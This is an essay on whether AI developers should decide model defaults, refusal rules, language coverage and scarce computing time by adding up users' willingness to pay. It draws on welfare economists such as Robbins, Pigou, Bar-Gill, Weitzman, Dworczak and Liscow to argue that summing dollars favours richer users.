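All of these calculations compare one person's wellbeing with another's. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that such comparisons have no place in economic science. Economists can ask people how much pork they would buy at different prices, or watch them at the market, he wrote, but nobody can check in the same way whether a meal satisfies one person more than another. On this view, saying that a dollar does more good for the poor expresses a value, however reasonable, and the total utilities of 0.1 and 0.8 have no scientific standing.

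But the totals of $19,990 and $15,984 are no better as measures of how much good each improvement does. Each person's payment is about Δu / v′(w), so the total is a sum of utility gains, each divided by that person's marginal utility of money. It ranks improvements by total utility only if v′(w) is the same for everyone, and Robbins said nobody could test that kind of claim about how much a dollar does for different people. If v′(w) is lower for richer people, the sum counts a richer person's gain more than an equal gain to a poorer person, even though it counts every dollar equally. A developer who uses the sum has then made a value judgement about whose gains matter more.

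Robbins wrote that his approach removed from economics any presumption that "the valuations of the market-place are ethically respectable". In *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?*, Colander argues that Robbins wanted to keep value judgements out of economic science but thought that applied policy had to include them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, Robbins called the practical implications of his differences with a fellow economist "very slender". A developer deciding how a model should treat millions of users is making policy, so Robbins's argument gives the developer no reason to prefer dollars to an explicit comparison of wellbeing.

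Someone could still add up dollars without claiming to measure wellbeing. On the Kaldor-Hicks test, the total shows only whether the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. But Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, point out that using unadjusted dollars in this way relies on assumptions that people dispute even within one country.

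The economist A. C. Pigou defended comparisons between people more directly. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he accepted that nobody can prove such comparisons correct, but argued that nobody can prove other people exist either, and everyone is quite sure they do. He reasoned that people from the same country are on average much alike in the ways observers can test, so they are probably much alike in other ways too, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who denied it. He claimed this only about groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds, and not about any two individuals. That is enough for a developer comparing thousands of richer users with thousands of poorer ones.

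But richer and poorer groups may differ because of their money. Pigou imagined two students with the same temperament who take the same holiday, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each is used to living that way, and Pigou saw no reason to think the rich student has a better time. He concluded that, in the long run, income above a moderate level may add little to welfare. If so, the marginal utility of money is very low for richer people, and adding up dollars is even more misleading than logarithmic utility implies.

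Pigou thought that people could rank satisfactions but not measure them. He called it meaningless to say that a curve of marginal utility is a rectangular hyperbola, which is the shape that logarithmic utility produces. If he was right, nobody can say that B does exactly eight times as much good as A, and estimates of η are more precise than anything they could describe. But one can still argue for B without those numbers, by pairing each of the 100 people whom A would help with one of the people whom B would help. In every pair, the person helped by B gains more, and B helps another 300 people as well. This argument requires only the judgement that one gain is larger than another, which Pigou allowed.

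### A stronger wish or more money behind it

The pairing argument assumes that the developer already knows who gains more, which payments don't show. A person may offer $100 for better legal answers because she wants them badly or because $100 means little to her. Under logarithmic utility, a $100 offer reflects a utility gain of about 0.005 if she has $20,000 and about 0.0005 if she has $200,000.

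Asking her about more things would not settle it. Suppose she would pay $30 for more accurate answers and $10 for a friendlier tone. She evidently wants accuracy three times as much as friendliness. If she had ten times as much money and the same wants, she would offer $300 and $100. But she would make the same offers if she had the same amount of money as now and wanted both things ten times as much, as long as the sums were still small for her. Her offers show how she ranks and weighs her own wants, but not how strong they are compared with anyone else's.

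*Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) examines a similar problem for a planner who cares about buyers' welfare. The planner sees what each buyer would pay but not her income or her taste, meaning how much she likes the product apart from what she can afford. For small purchases, the planner can value a dollar to buyers who would pay a given price at their average marginal utility of money.

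Suppose 100 users would each pay $100 for a feature, of whom 90 have incomes of $200,000 and 10 have incomes of $20,000. Another 100 users, split evenly between the same two incomes, would each pay $20. Under logarithmic utility, the feature is worth an average of 0.00095 units per person in the first group and 0.00055 in the second. The first group offers five times as much money but wants the feature only 1.7 times as much. The ten poorer users in the first group account for more than half of that group's total gain. The developer could not calculate any of this without knowing the users' incomes.

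People who would pay more usually have more money, so a dollar tends to mean less to them. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* shows that the opposite can happen only when differences in taste are strong enough to outweigh differences in income. That might be true of medical or legal advice from an assistant, if the people who want it most can't afford a doctor or a lawyer. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) also allows for both possibilities, and notes that the relationship between what people would pay and how much weight their welfare should get may differ between markets. A developer therefore can't assume that high payments always come from richer people with weaker wants.

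Even income data would not fully separate the two explanations, because the same payments fit different values of η. Suppose users with ten times the income would pay ten times as much for the feature. They want it as much as the poorer users do if η is 1, but about three times as much if η is 0.5.

Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that some benefit is worth the same to everyone. Hammitt gives the example of a small cut in the risk of death. If a richer person would pay five times as much for it as a poorer person, researchers infer that a dollar is worth a fifth as much to the richer person. The assumption is plausible for survival, though open to question, since an older person has fewer years to gain. It is much less plausible for most of what an AI assistant does. A lawyer may gain more from better contract advice than a retired teacher would, and researchers who assumed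 equal gains would attribute the whole difference in what the two would pay to the lawyer's money.

In the chatbot survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, income was only weakly linked to the dollar values people gave, and this result is ambiguous for the same reason. If a dollar is worth less to richer people, similar sums from rich and poor respondents mean that chatbots matter more to the poorer ones, a difference the dollar figures don't show.

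## Private purchases and shared model behaviour

If a lawyer pays $50 for a long computing job that costs an AI company $40 to run, her wealth harms nobody, because she covers the cost herself and other customers can still buy what they want. Her wealth becomes a problem when the company treats her $50 as evidence of how a model should behave for everyone, because she then has more say than poorer users over what other people get.

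Bar-Gill's essay, which is about government policy, turns on a similar distinction. Bar-Gill asks whether the people who benefit from a policy also pay for it, and whether the government values the benefit at each person's own willingness to pay (WTP) or at one average for the whole population. That gives four cases:

| | Each person's own WTP | One average for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other people pay | Favours richer people | Works for benefits that everyone wants about equally |
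| The people who benefit pay | Weighs benefit against cost correctly | Overcharges poorer people and denies richer people things worth buying |

### When other people pay

When general taxes pay for better schools, the families who gain don't pay according to how much they gain. Suppose a government can afford one of two such projects, each of which helps one person, and it chooses the one whose beneficiary would pay more. Bar-Gill calculates how much more good the poorer person's project could do and still lose. He uses logarithmic utility and US wealth data from 2016:

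| | 60th and 40th percentiles | 70th and 30th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of each person | $170,000 and $50,000 | $280,000 and $19,000 |
| Ratio of wealth | 3.4 | 14.7 |
| Smallest benefit in his tables | 3.44 times | 14.29 times |
| Largest benefit in his tables | 16.67 times | 200 times |

For small benefits, the answer is the ratio of the two people's wealth (14.29 differs from 14.7 only because of rounding). The 200 comes from the limit on what the poorer person can pay. Bar-Gill puts basic needs at 13.5% of median wealth, or about $13,500, so the person with $19,000 can offer at most $5,500, which is 2% of the richer person's wealth. The ratio can exceed 200 because it keeps growing as the poorer person has more at stake.

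These figures probably overstate the problem, because Bar-Gill takes a formula based on income data and applies it to wealth. The result also depends on the formula. When Bar-Gill uses the square root of wealth instead, so that the value of a dollar falls more slowly as wealth rises, the ratio for small benefits drops from 14.7 to 3.8. Willingness to pay still favours the richer person under both formulas, and Bar-Gill says he wants to show how to measure the distortion, not to defend a particular formula.

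A government can avoid the distortion by using the average willingness to pay for everyone. US agencies do this when they value a reduction in the risk of death, so a project that saves 2,000 poor people beats one that saves 1,000 rich people, whatever either group would pay. But the US Department of Transportation values an hour saved more highly for passengers on planes and high-speed trains than for passengers on intercity buses, on the grounds that plane and train passengers are richer and would pay more.

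An average works only if people want the benefit about equally. Everyone wants to stay alive, but interest in opera varies, so an average value for better opera houses would be a poor measure of how much a new one would help the people of a particular town.

### When the people who benefit pay

Suppose a government requires carmakers to add a safety feature that raises the price of a car by $300. A poorer buyer would pay only $100 for it, because she needs the other $200 for rent, while a richer buyer would pay $1,000. The feature may protect them equally well, but forcing the poorer buyer to purchase it would make her worse off by her own judgement. Bar-Gill calls it "a feature, not a bug" that individual WTP leads to different decisions for the two buyers. He adds that relying on individual WTP can still widen inequality, because richer people end up with more of the expensive improvements.

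Requiring everyone to buy a benefit based on average willingness to pay can harm poorer people. In Bar-Gill's example, one person has wealth of $280,000 and the other has $19,000, and the average of what they would pay for a small benefit is 7.85 times what the poorer person would pay. If a government required everyone to buy any benefit that cost less than the average, she could have to pay nearly 7.85 times what it was worth to her. For large benefits, Bar-Gill gives a figure of 9.38 times, but he seems to have used the wrong person's wealth. With $19,000, his formula gives almost 25 times, because the poorer person can pay at most $5,500 and the richer one $266,500, which average $136,000.

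The richer person also loses, because the average willingness to pay for small benefits is 53% of his. The government would therefore reject a feature that cost 60% of what it was worth to him.

Many real policies fall between these cases. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Willingness to Pay Versus Welfare* that an inefficient policy can still increase welfare when people don't pay for all the benefits they receive. If the carmaker absorbed $250 of the $300 cost, the poorer buyer would pay $50 for something worth $100 to her. The rule would leave her better off, even though the feature costs more than she is willing to pay for it.

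### How the distortion can grow

Bar-Gill also argues that relying on willingness to pay can make it less informative. If a government chooses policies based on what people would pay for them, richer people get more of the policies they want. Some of those policies make them richer still, so they can outbid others by more the next time.

The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose that equal numbers of lawyers and care workers use it, and that lawyers earn $100,000 and care workers $50,000. Each year the developer can make an improvement for one group or the other. It picks the one that users would pay more for in total, which raises that group's income by 5%. Under logarithmic utility, the care workers' improvement wins in the first year only if it does more than twice as much good as the lawyers'. If the lawyers win ten times in a row, they will earn $163,000, and the care workers'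 improvement will have to do about 3.3 times as much good. The developer adopted WTP to learn who would gain most, and each of these decisions makes it a less accurate measure of that.

People who foresee this will pay more to win the first decision, and may borrow against what they expect to gain from it. Bar-Gill concludes that expected differences in wealth could distort the first choice even between two people who start out equally rich. If only one of them looks ahead, that person can win even if the other's policies would do more good over time.

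How much this matters depends on how much the choices change people's incomes, which Bar-Gill doesn't estimate. A friendlier tone raises hardly anyone's income, but better help with paid work might, and it could also narrow the income gap if it mostly helped people with low wages. Bar-Gill notes that inequality can fall over time if a government uses only averages.

### Which parts of an AI model are shared

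A customer who buys more computing time is like the car buyer who pays for her own safety feature. Suppose someone on a low income would pay only $5 for the job that costs $40 to run. The company could run it for her for free, but she would rather have $40, or even $10. Her problem is that she has little money, and changing how the company sells computing time is a poor way to fix that.

Other choices affect many people at once:

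- **Defaults** apply to everyone who leaves them alone. If richer users' payments decide the default, others lose only the effort of changing it, provided they know that they can.
- **Refusal rules** leave users less choice, and they affect people who never use the model. A rule against helping someone track a former partner protects the partner, who may not be a customer and whose payments would therefore never show how much the rule is worth.
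- **Language coverage** depends on where the developer spends its effort. If 5 million speakers of one language would each pay $10 for better answers, and 40 million speakers of another would each pay $1, the first language wins by $50 million to $40 million.
- **Research priorities** determine what later models can do, including for people who can't yet afford one.

If a developer settles these questions by adding up what each person would pay, it falls in the top left cell of Bar-Gill's table, where WTP works worst. Whitfill and Slocum's training method would also belong there if the prices came from users with different incomes. Real payments would not change this, because a user who bids and pays $6 for a week with an assistant is paying only for her own week, not for the effect of her bid on everyone else's model.

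Average willingness to pay would help with some shared choices. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a dangerous error about a medicine, so a developer could use one value for avoiding it across all users and languages. OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark already uses one average per activity, but most of its activities are not valued so widely. Help with finding childcare is worth a lot to some parents and nothing to most other people, so its average depends on how many parents there are and how much money they have.

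Relying on average willingness to pay can also hurt some users when a company bundles features. Suppose subscribers would pay $8 a month on average for a video tool, and the company adds it to its only plan and raises the price by $5. A subscriber who would pay only $1 for the tool is $4 a month worse off if she stays, and she loses the assistant if she cancels. Selling the tool separately would let each subscriber decide whether to buy it, instead of the company deciding for everyone. Companies can also let each user choose some of a model's behaviour, such as its tone or level of detail.

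### Purchases that affect other people

Selling something separately doesn't always make it private. With a paid plan for faster answers, subscribers cover the cost of their own speed if the company can rent more chips whenever demand rises. But when every chip is busy, each subscriber's answer delays someone else's. Her payment covers the electricity and chip rental, but not what the other person loses by waiting. An auction would make her pay what the next bidder would have paid, but that amount depends on his wealth as well as how badly he needs the answer.

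In *Issues with using willingness to pay as a primary tool*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter imagines an extreme case in which Warren Buffett buys every ticket to a football final because he likes to watch games in an empty stadium. He is the highest bidder for every seat, but few people would say that the seats have gone where they do the most good.

Sometimes one group pays for a feature that everybody gets. Suppose law firms give a developer $1 million to make its model cite court cases more accurately. If this covers the whole cost and nobody dislikes the change, other users benefit for free and the firms' wealth harms no one. But suppose the developer has only one team that could do the work, and that team would otherwise have improved the model's advice on claiming welfare benefits. Claimants then miss out on better advice. They might have gained more than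 the law firms and still been unable to raise $1 million, especially since each of them could wait for the others to pay.

If the improvement cost $1.2 million, the firms' money would not cover it and the developer would not make it, even if other users would gain far more than the missing $200,000.

Personal settings can harm people outside the transaction. Suppose a landlord pays $50 for a setting that makes an assistant write more intimidating letters to his tenants. His payment covers the company's costs but not the harm to a tenant. If the company asked her what she would pay to prevent the letters, she might have only $30 left after rent and food, so the landlord would outbid her. If it asked what she would accept to put up with them, she might say $2,000. The company first has to decide whether she has a right to be free of such letters, and it can't work that out from either sum.

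### Who should get scarce computing time

A company can sell time on a busy chip to the highest bidder or give every user the same allowance, but it can't divide up a refusal rule that everyone has to share.

The argument for selling is strongest when supply can grow. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) makes this case for competitive industries, where a sudden rise in demand mostly increases production and raises prices only a little. It adds that society loses little if only the wealthy can afford designer handbags, but can lose a great deal if only they can afford scarce food, water or housing.

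The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, worked out when a price distributes a fixed supply better than equal rations do. He defined each person's ideal amount as what she would buy if everyone had the same income. He measured how far each system's allocations were from that ideal, squaring the gaps so that large ones counted for more.

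Suppose a company has ten hours of computing time per user, and that half of the users should ideally get 13 hours and the other half seven. Equal rations would leave everyone three hours from their ideal, a squared error of nine. Now suppose the company sells the hours instead, and in each group the richer half buys two hours more than the ideal and the poorer half buys two hours less. Everyone is then two hours from their ideal, a squared error of four, so selling is better. If differences in money shifted purchases by four hours, the squared error would be 16, and rations would be better.

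In general, the advantage of selling is

variance of need − variance due to income

Here the variance of need is how much purchases vary among people with the same income. Weitzman assumes that need and income are unrelated, so the two variances add up to the total variance of purchases. Selling is better if more than half of that total is variance among people with the same income. In the example, the share is 9 out of 13 when money changes purchases by two hours, and 9 out of 25 when it changes them by four. A company that knew its customers' incomes could estimate this share from its sales records. A higher price makes income matter more, so the case for rations gets stronger as the shortage gets worse.

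Weitzman's test measures only whether the hours reach the people who need them. It leaves out what happens to the money, which he warns might be "the most relevant consideration of all". If users could sell their rations, a poorer user might sell hours to a richer one, and both would be better off, yet the result might be further from the ideal. Weitzman meant the test for goods that a society may want to distribute by need as an end in itself, such as medical care, education and legal aid. Computing time for medical advice fits that description better than computing time for holiday pictures.

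### When a low offer is a sign of poverty

In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study a planner who wants to maximise total utility from both money and the good being traded. The planner can't see how much each person values the good or an extra dollar, only what people do at different prices. Dworczak and colleagues noted in a 2018 draft that someone in great need and someone with great wealth can make the same offer, so the planner has to rely on averages. If most people who make low offers are poor, the planner has a reason to help those who make them.

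In the best system, buyers can always get the good at a high price, and the planner may also offer a lower price that gives them only a chance of getting it. People who badly want the good and can afford it pay the high price. The planner can then charge the others less, and splits any money left over equally among everyone on the poorer side of the market, whether or not they trade.

The lottery is wasteful because it sometimes gives the good to a person who wants it less. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) presents a simplified model in which buyers' offers are spread evenly and all the revenue is returned to them in equal shares. In this model, selling at a single price is best unless a dollar is worth, on average, more than twice as much to the people who would pay some particular amount as it is to buyers in general.

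The supplement to the 2021 paper explains why the threshold is two, using a market with poor sellers. Suppose the planner raises the price that sellers receive by a dollar and chooses by lot among those who want to sell. This costs a dollar for each sale, but about half of the benefit is lost because the lottery picks some sellers who are less keen to sell. Dworczak and colleagues conclude that, for the price rise to be worthwhile, the sellers who receive the extra money must value it at least twice as much as the people who give it up. Similar reasoning applies to buyers.

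The condition is hard to meet. Suppose 20% of potential buyers earn $20,000 and the rest earn $200,000, and utility is logarithmic, so a dollar matters ten times as much to a poorer buyer. A lottery can be worthwhile only if poorer buyers make up more than 51% of the people who would pay some particular amount. If half of all potential buyers earned $20,000, the condition could never hold, because a dollar would be worth only 1.8 times the average to the poorer half. When that many buyers are poor, equal cash payments already reach many of the people who need them.

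A single price can be set above cost. Suppose an hour of computing time costs $40 to supply and buyers' offers are spread evenly from $0 to $100. A dollar is worth 1.5 times the average to people who would offer nothing, falling steadily to 0.5 times for those who would offer $100. Dworczak's formula then gives a price of about $52. The buyers are richer than average, and the $12 profit on each hour is shared equally among everyone, including people who can't afford to buy. An ordinary company keeps the profit, so this argument for selling computing time to the highest bidders doesn't automatically apply to it.

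In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) say that willingness to pay is most likely to reflect wealth more than need when the seller can't see people's incomes, only people with high incomes could afford the good at the market price, and the good is essential, so that personal taste explains little of the difference between offers. They expect markets to be best in many and perhaps most situations, including for most affordable, everyday goods. By these criteria, a company has little reason to ration a cheap plan for writing emails, but more reason to ration a long, expensive medical analysis when chips are scarce.

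The size of the shortage matters too. The 2018 draft claimed that rationing buyers is never best when the planner can make cash payments, because the poorest people don't buy at all. But the published supplement proves that rationing can be best if all buyers would pay well above what the good is worth to any seller, supply falls just short of demand, and a dollar is worth more than twice as much as average to the buyers who would pay least. A high price would then shut out only a few people, most of them poor.

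A company may also know that a group of users is poor, for instance because of where they live, but be unable to send them cash. Akbarpour and colleagues find that the company should then offer its lowest-quality version for free if everyone in the group wants the service at least a little and their money would do more good left with them than paid to the company. For an AI company, that could mean a free basic model with limited access and a better one at a reduced price.

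## The efficiency defence and the replies to it

Many economists agree that adding up dollars favours richer people and still recommend it. The law professor Liscow illustrates their advice in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018) with a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and those of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, though a park would do as much good in either place. On the standard view, the city should build a park only in the rich neighbourhood.

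Defenders of this view argue that the city should do whatever people would pay the most for, after subtracting the cost, because that creates the most value to share out. If the result is too unequal, the government should tax richer people and give the money to poorer ones, because doing so costs less than building a park for twice what its users would pay. A city also makes many decisions, so most people should gain over the years even if nobody compensates them for the decisions that go against them.

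### Winners who could pay

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test behind this advice in 1939. A change is Kaldor-Hicks efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them.

In the earlier example, improvement A is worth about $200 to each of 100 richer people, and improvement B is worth about $40 to each of 400 poorer people. If the developer chooses A and each richer person pays $164, that raises $16,400, enough to give each poorer person $41. The poorer people would then have about $1 more than B was worth to them, and the richer people would still be about $36 ahead, so everyone would be better off than with B.

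The defence works if people make these payments, because a developer who chose B to help the poorer group would then leave that group with less than it could have had. But A passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if nobody pays the $164. In that case the 400 people get nothing, and the developer has passed up B, which would have done eight times as much good under logarithmic utility.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and that undoing it can then pass too. Suppose a company gives Mira two hours of coding help a week and Tom one hour of language tutoring. It considers cutting Mira's help to one hour and raising Tom's to two. Both like variety, so Mira would happily swap her second hour of coding for half an hour of tutoring, and Tom would swap his second hour of tutoring for half an hour of coding.

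The change passes the test because Tom gains an hour from it and could give Mira half, leaving both better off than before. Once the company has made the change, reversing it also passes, because Mira would regain an hour of coding and could give Tom half. If Tom had actually given Mira the half hour, neither of them would want to go back.

Liscow explains that the answer depends on whether an analyst uses the distribution of wealth before or after the change. University of Utah economists Glick and Lozada complain that almost no law and economics textbook hints at such problems. The problem is probably minor for most decisions about a model, since a new default hardly changes what anyone owns. It could matter for a model that takes over a whole kind of work and changes many people's incomes.

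### Posner's wealth and Dworkin's book

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, thought courts should treat maximising wealth as a goal in its own right. He used "wealth" to mean the total that people would pay for what they have, not the money in their bank accounts. The economist Ng quotes his claim that maximising wealth is "an ethically attractive guide to social policy".

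Posner (1980) defended efficiency by appealing to consent in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has accepted the loss, as long as nobody cheated her. Posner argued that people accept their losses under efficient rules in a similar way, because they can expect to gain from such rules overall. It would have been rational for them to agree, though they never actually did.

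The philosopher Jules Coleman replied that this kind of consent adds nothing, as the legal scholar Craswell (1992) recounts. If the only reason to think people would have agreed to a rule is that the rule is efficient, the argument still rests entirely on efficiency. The lottery is also a poor comparison for the parks, because the residents of the poor neighbourhood can predict that they will keep losing, while a person who buys a ticket doesn't know whether she will win.

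Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, questioned whether more wealth, in Posner's sense, is good at all. Suppose Derek would sell his book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. If someone takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing, wealth rises by a dollar, but Dworkin saw no way in which things had improved. In his harsher version of the example, Derek is poor and sick, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. Wealth still rises by a dollar, but total wellbeing falls.

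Liscow points out that in many markets Derek and Amartya would have traded, at $2.50 for example, and both would have gained. The example is therefore a weak objection to ordinary buying and selling, but it closely fits shared model behaviour. A user who would accept $2 to put up with a new default can't sell her consent to a user who would pay $3 for the change. If the developer adds up the dollars and changes the default, she loses out without being paid, as Derek does when his book is taken.

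Few scholars now defend wealth as an end in itself, and Liscow cites a claim that Posner himself moved on to other goals. The more common view is that wellbeing is what matters and total WTP is a practical way to pursue it. Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, argues that maximising wealth can be a useful stand-in for maximising social welfare, which is much harder to calculate. Whether it is a good stand-in depends largely on what else happens to the people who lose.

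### Why taxes may redistribute more cheaply

If a dollar does more good for poorer people, courts could favour them when making legal rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that the government should help them through taxes instead, even though taxes discourage work.

Suppose people with high incomes pay 30% of each extra dollar in tax, and a court adopts an inefficient rule that moves another 1% of their income to the poor. They keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, just as they would if the court kept the efficient rule and the government raised the tax to 31%. The two policies discourage work equally, but the inefficient rule also distorts whatever the court is regulating. Other scholars call this the double distortion.

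Kaplow and Shavell give an example in which people pay for the harm they cause under an efficient rule, and accidents cost each person an average of $1,000 a year, including the cost of being careful. A court could instead set higher damages for richer people, so that accidents cost $500 for someone with no income and $2,000 for someone with an income of $100,000. But richer people would then spend too much on avoiding accidents and poorer people too little. If incomes were spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the average cost would rise to $1,250.

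The government could do better by keeping the efficient rule and changing the tax. In the example, it raises the tax rate from 20% to 21.5% and gives people with no income an extra $500. Each person is then as well off as under the court's redistributive rule and has the same reason to work. The government also has $250 per person left over, which it can use to make everybody better off.

An inefficient rule can still be worthwhile if it makes leisure less attractive and so offsets some of the income tax's discouragement of work. In a later reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell say that such benefits would arise only "in a very indirect manner". They also admit that changing the tax wouldn't help literally everyone, since people with the same income may be affected differently.

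A review in the online law journal Jotwell calls the logic unassailable within the model, but says people have often taken it to prove much more than it does. The argument shows that a government can do better by changing the tax than by changing the rule, but not that it will change the tax. Kaplow and Shavell consider the objection that a legislature may redistribute too little because of who holds political power. They answer that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing, and they leave aside what courts should do in a democracy.

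### Whether the money follows

Liscow accepts the argument about taxes for the sake of discussion but questions whether the political system would compensate poorer people hurt by a policy, as the defence requires. He quotes Kaplow's later suggestion that there may be "a sort of political equilibrium" in how much a society redistributes, so that voters would push the distribution back towards what they wanted. But the effects of a policy may instead last, because legislation has to get past many people who can block it, voters don't follow the details, and small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

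There is little evidence on whether poorer people are compensated when a policy favours richer people, as the defence needs them to be. Liscow cites his own study of state courts that ordered more spending on schools, mostly to the benefit of poorer people. States did not offset these gains through taxes or other spending, even decades later. But another study looked at court orders to spend more on prisons, and found that states seem to have paid for them by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. Neither study tested whether poorer people were compensated for a policy that favoured richer people. Liscow says he doesn't know which assumption about politics is right, and works out what follows if a policy's effects are not offset.

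Compensation can also arrive too late. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

### Whether gains even out

Hicks thought in 1941 that compensation might not be necessary. He argued that if a society kept adopting changes that passed the test, almost everyone would very probably be better off after a long enough time.

He could be right if the winners vary enough. Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions, and each one gives each member of one group $10 and costs each member of another, equally large group $6. If each group is equally likely to win each time, people in both groups can expect to end up $200 ahead, and the chance that a given group loses overall is under 1%. But if the richer group wins 80 of the 100 decisions, its members gain $680 each and the poorer group's members lose $280 each, even though the total gain is the same in both cases.

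Liscow's main contribution is a way to tell which of these cases to expect. He compares what people would pay to stop a factory's pollution, which the factory could do by installing scrubbers for $5,000:

| Who suffers from the pollution | Would pay to stop it | Efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rich owner of a laundromat | $10,000 | Factory installs scrubbers |
| Poor owner of a laundromat | $10,000 | Factory installs scrubbers |
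| Rich homeowner | $10,000 | Factory installs scrubbers |
| Poor homeowner | $2,500 | Factory pollutes and pays nothing |

Either laundromat would have to spend $10,000 on an air purifier to get clothes clean, so the owner's wealth makes no difference. Liscow calls a policy like this neutral, because a dollar of profit is worth a dollar to anyone. He notes that poorer owners may offer less if they can't borrow or can't afford to take a risk. The homeowners care about their health, and the richer one can afford to pay more for it, but gets clean air without paying. Liscow calls this kind of policy rich-biased.

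He also describes poor-biased policies, where poorer people would pay more. Better bus services might be one, since richer people often have cars. But such policies are rare, because richer people spend more on most things. An analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency found that when income doubles, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death rises by 70% to 110%. So it is plausible that the gains from neutral policies even out over time, but implausible that the gains from rich-biased policies do.

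The distinction also weakens the claim that efficient policies make an economy grow. In the laundromat case, under the efficient rule the factory spends $5,000 instead of the laundromat spending $10,000, so businesses have another $5,000 to invest. But giving clean air to the rich homeowner instead of the poor one adds nothing to investment.

### Richtown and Poortown

To show how large the bias can be, Liscow invents two towns of equal size. People in Richtown have $9 each and people in Poortown have $1. Utility is logarithmic in both income and clean air. Each town starts with one unit of clean air, and the government has ten more units to give out, which would help people equally in either town.

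Liscow says the efficient choice is to give all ten units to Richtown for free, though his formula would give Poortown 0.2 of a unit. An equal split produces more total utility. He then imagines someone with $5 who doesn't know which town she will live in. She would give up 45% of her income to have the equal split instead of the efficient one, or 40% if Poortown gets its 0.2 of a unit. This undermines Posner's appeal to consent, because someone who could turn out rich or poor would be irrational to agree to the efficient choice.

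If the towns could trade, the government could do better still by giving Poortown 9.8 units. Poortown would sell 4.8 to Richtown for $4, leaving both towns with the same amount of clean air and the same income. The person who didn't know which town she would live in would give up 67% of her income for that result. This example fits an allowance of computing time better than a refusal rule, because only the allowance is something a company could let users sell.

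These numbers depend on the ninefold gap in income and on logarithmic utility. But classifying policies as neutral or biased requires no theory of utility, since it depends only on whether people would pay more for something as they get richer.

Liscow lists areas where some evidence suggests poorer people get less, including parks, safe roads and drug research, but he says this doesn't show that efficiency analysis was the cause. Cheap land, racism and weak political power could all produce the same pattern. He claims instead that efficiency analysis would justify the pattern. His clearest example of an official procedure with this bias is the Department of Transportation's practice of placing a higher value on plane passengers' time. Applicants for some federal transport grants have had to use that value in their calculations.

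He still recommends that governments keep efficient policies if they are neutral, or if they are rich-biased but compensation is likely. If a rich-biased policy's effects will probably last, he recommends that governments treat rich and poor people alike, for example by using one value of time for all travellers.

### A developer in the government's place

Liscow's distinction applies well to AI. If a model saves a shop $1,000 by making fewer mistakes in invoices, the owner would pay up to $1,000 for the improvement whether she is rich or poor. A developer can therefore add up what businesses would pay for such improvements to get a reasonable measure of the money they would save. When people want a model for their health, their children's education or their own enjoyment, the total they would pay no longer measures money saved, and richer users count for more.

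Saving people time is harder to classify. An hour may be worth $100 to a lawyer and $15 to a care worker because that is what each could earn in it. Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example, in which a precaution that takes an hour and prevents $15 of harm is worthwhile for someone who earns $10 an hour but not for someone who earns $20. The higher value of the lawyer's hour reflects extra output if the lawyer would spend it working, but it mostly reflects the difference in incomes if both people would spend the hour with their children.

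Making a feature available to everyone doesn't remove the bias. Liscow gives the example of medical research. A government may give cures to everybody for free, but if it uses WTP to decide which diseases to study, it will spend more on Alzheimer's disease than on malaria, because richer people are more likely to live long enough to get Alzheimer's. A developer that gives everyone the same model can similarly favour richer people if it uses WTP to decide what the model should be good at.

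The argument about taxes is much weaker for a developer than for a government. If the developer chooses improvement A, it can't tax the 100 people who gain, and no tax authority will know that it passed over the other 400. Better medical answers don't show up as income, so an income tax collects nothing from them unless the government raises its rates. The two groups may also live in different countries. The United States can tax an American lawyer who gains from a model, but its tax system won't pass the money to a Kenyan farmer who lost out, and foreign aid is unlikely to change in response to the developer's choices.

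Liscow thinks compensation is more likely when a change is large and visible, when the institution that made it can also tax, and when the people it hurts are organised. A change in how a model is trained usually meets none of these conditions. The users who would have benefited from a different choice may never learn that another choice was possible.

The second half of Kaplow and Shavell's argument is also weaker here. A court that sets damages by income gives each person a reason to earn less. But if a developer gives more weight to what poorer users want, someone who gets a pay rise still has the same model. She loses only if the things she wants help with change as she gets richer, and few people would turn down a pay rise for that reason. The developer does still give up improvements that people would pay more for. In the example, choosing B over A gives up about $4,000 of total WTP.

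Kaplow and Shavell also argue that a rule that favours one party to a contract usually redistributes little between the parties, because the price adjusts. Similarly, a developer that makes its subscription plan better for poorer subscribers may be able to charge more for it. But everyone on the plan pays the same increase, so the change can still help poorer subscribers at the expense of richer ones.

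A defender can also question whether developers should make such decisions. *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules* mentions that some scholars oppose redistribution by judges because they think judges aren't competent to do it. Developers know even less than judges about the incomes and needs of the people affected. That is a good reason to be cautious about choosing weights, but adding up dollars also involves a choice of weights, one that favours richer people.

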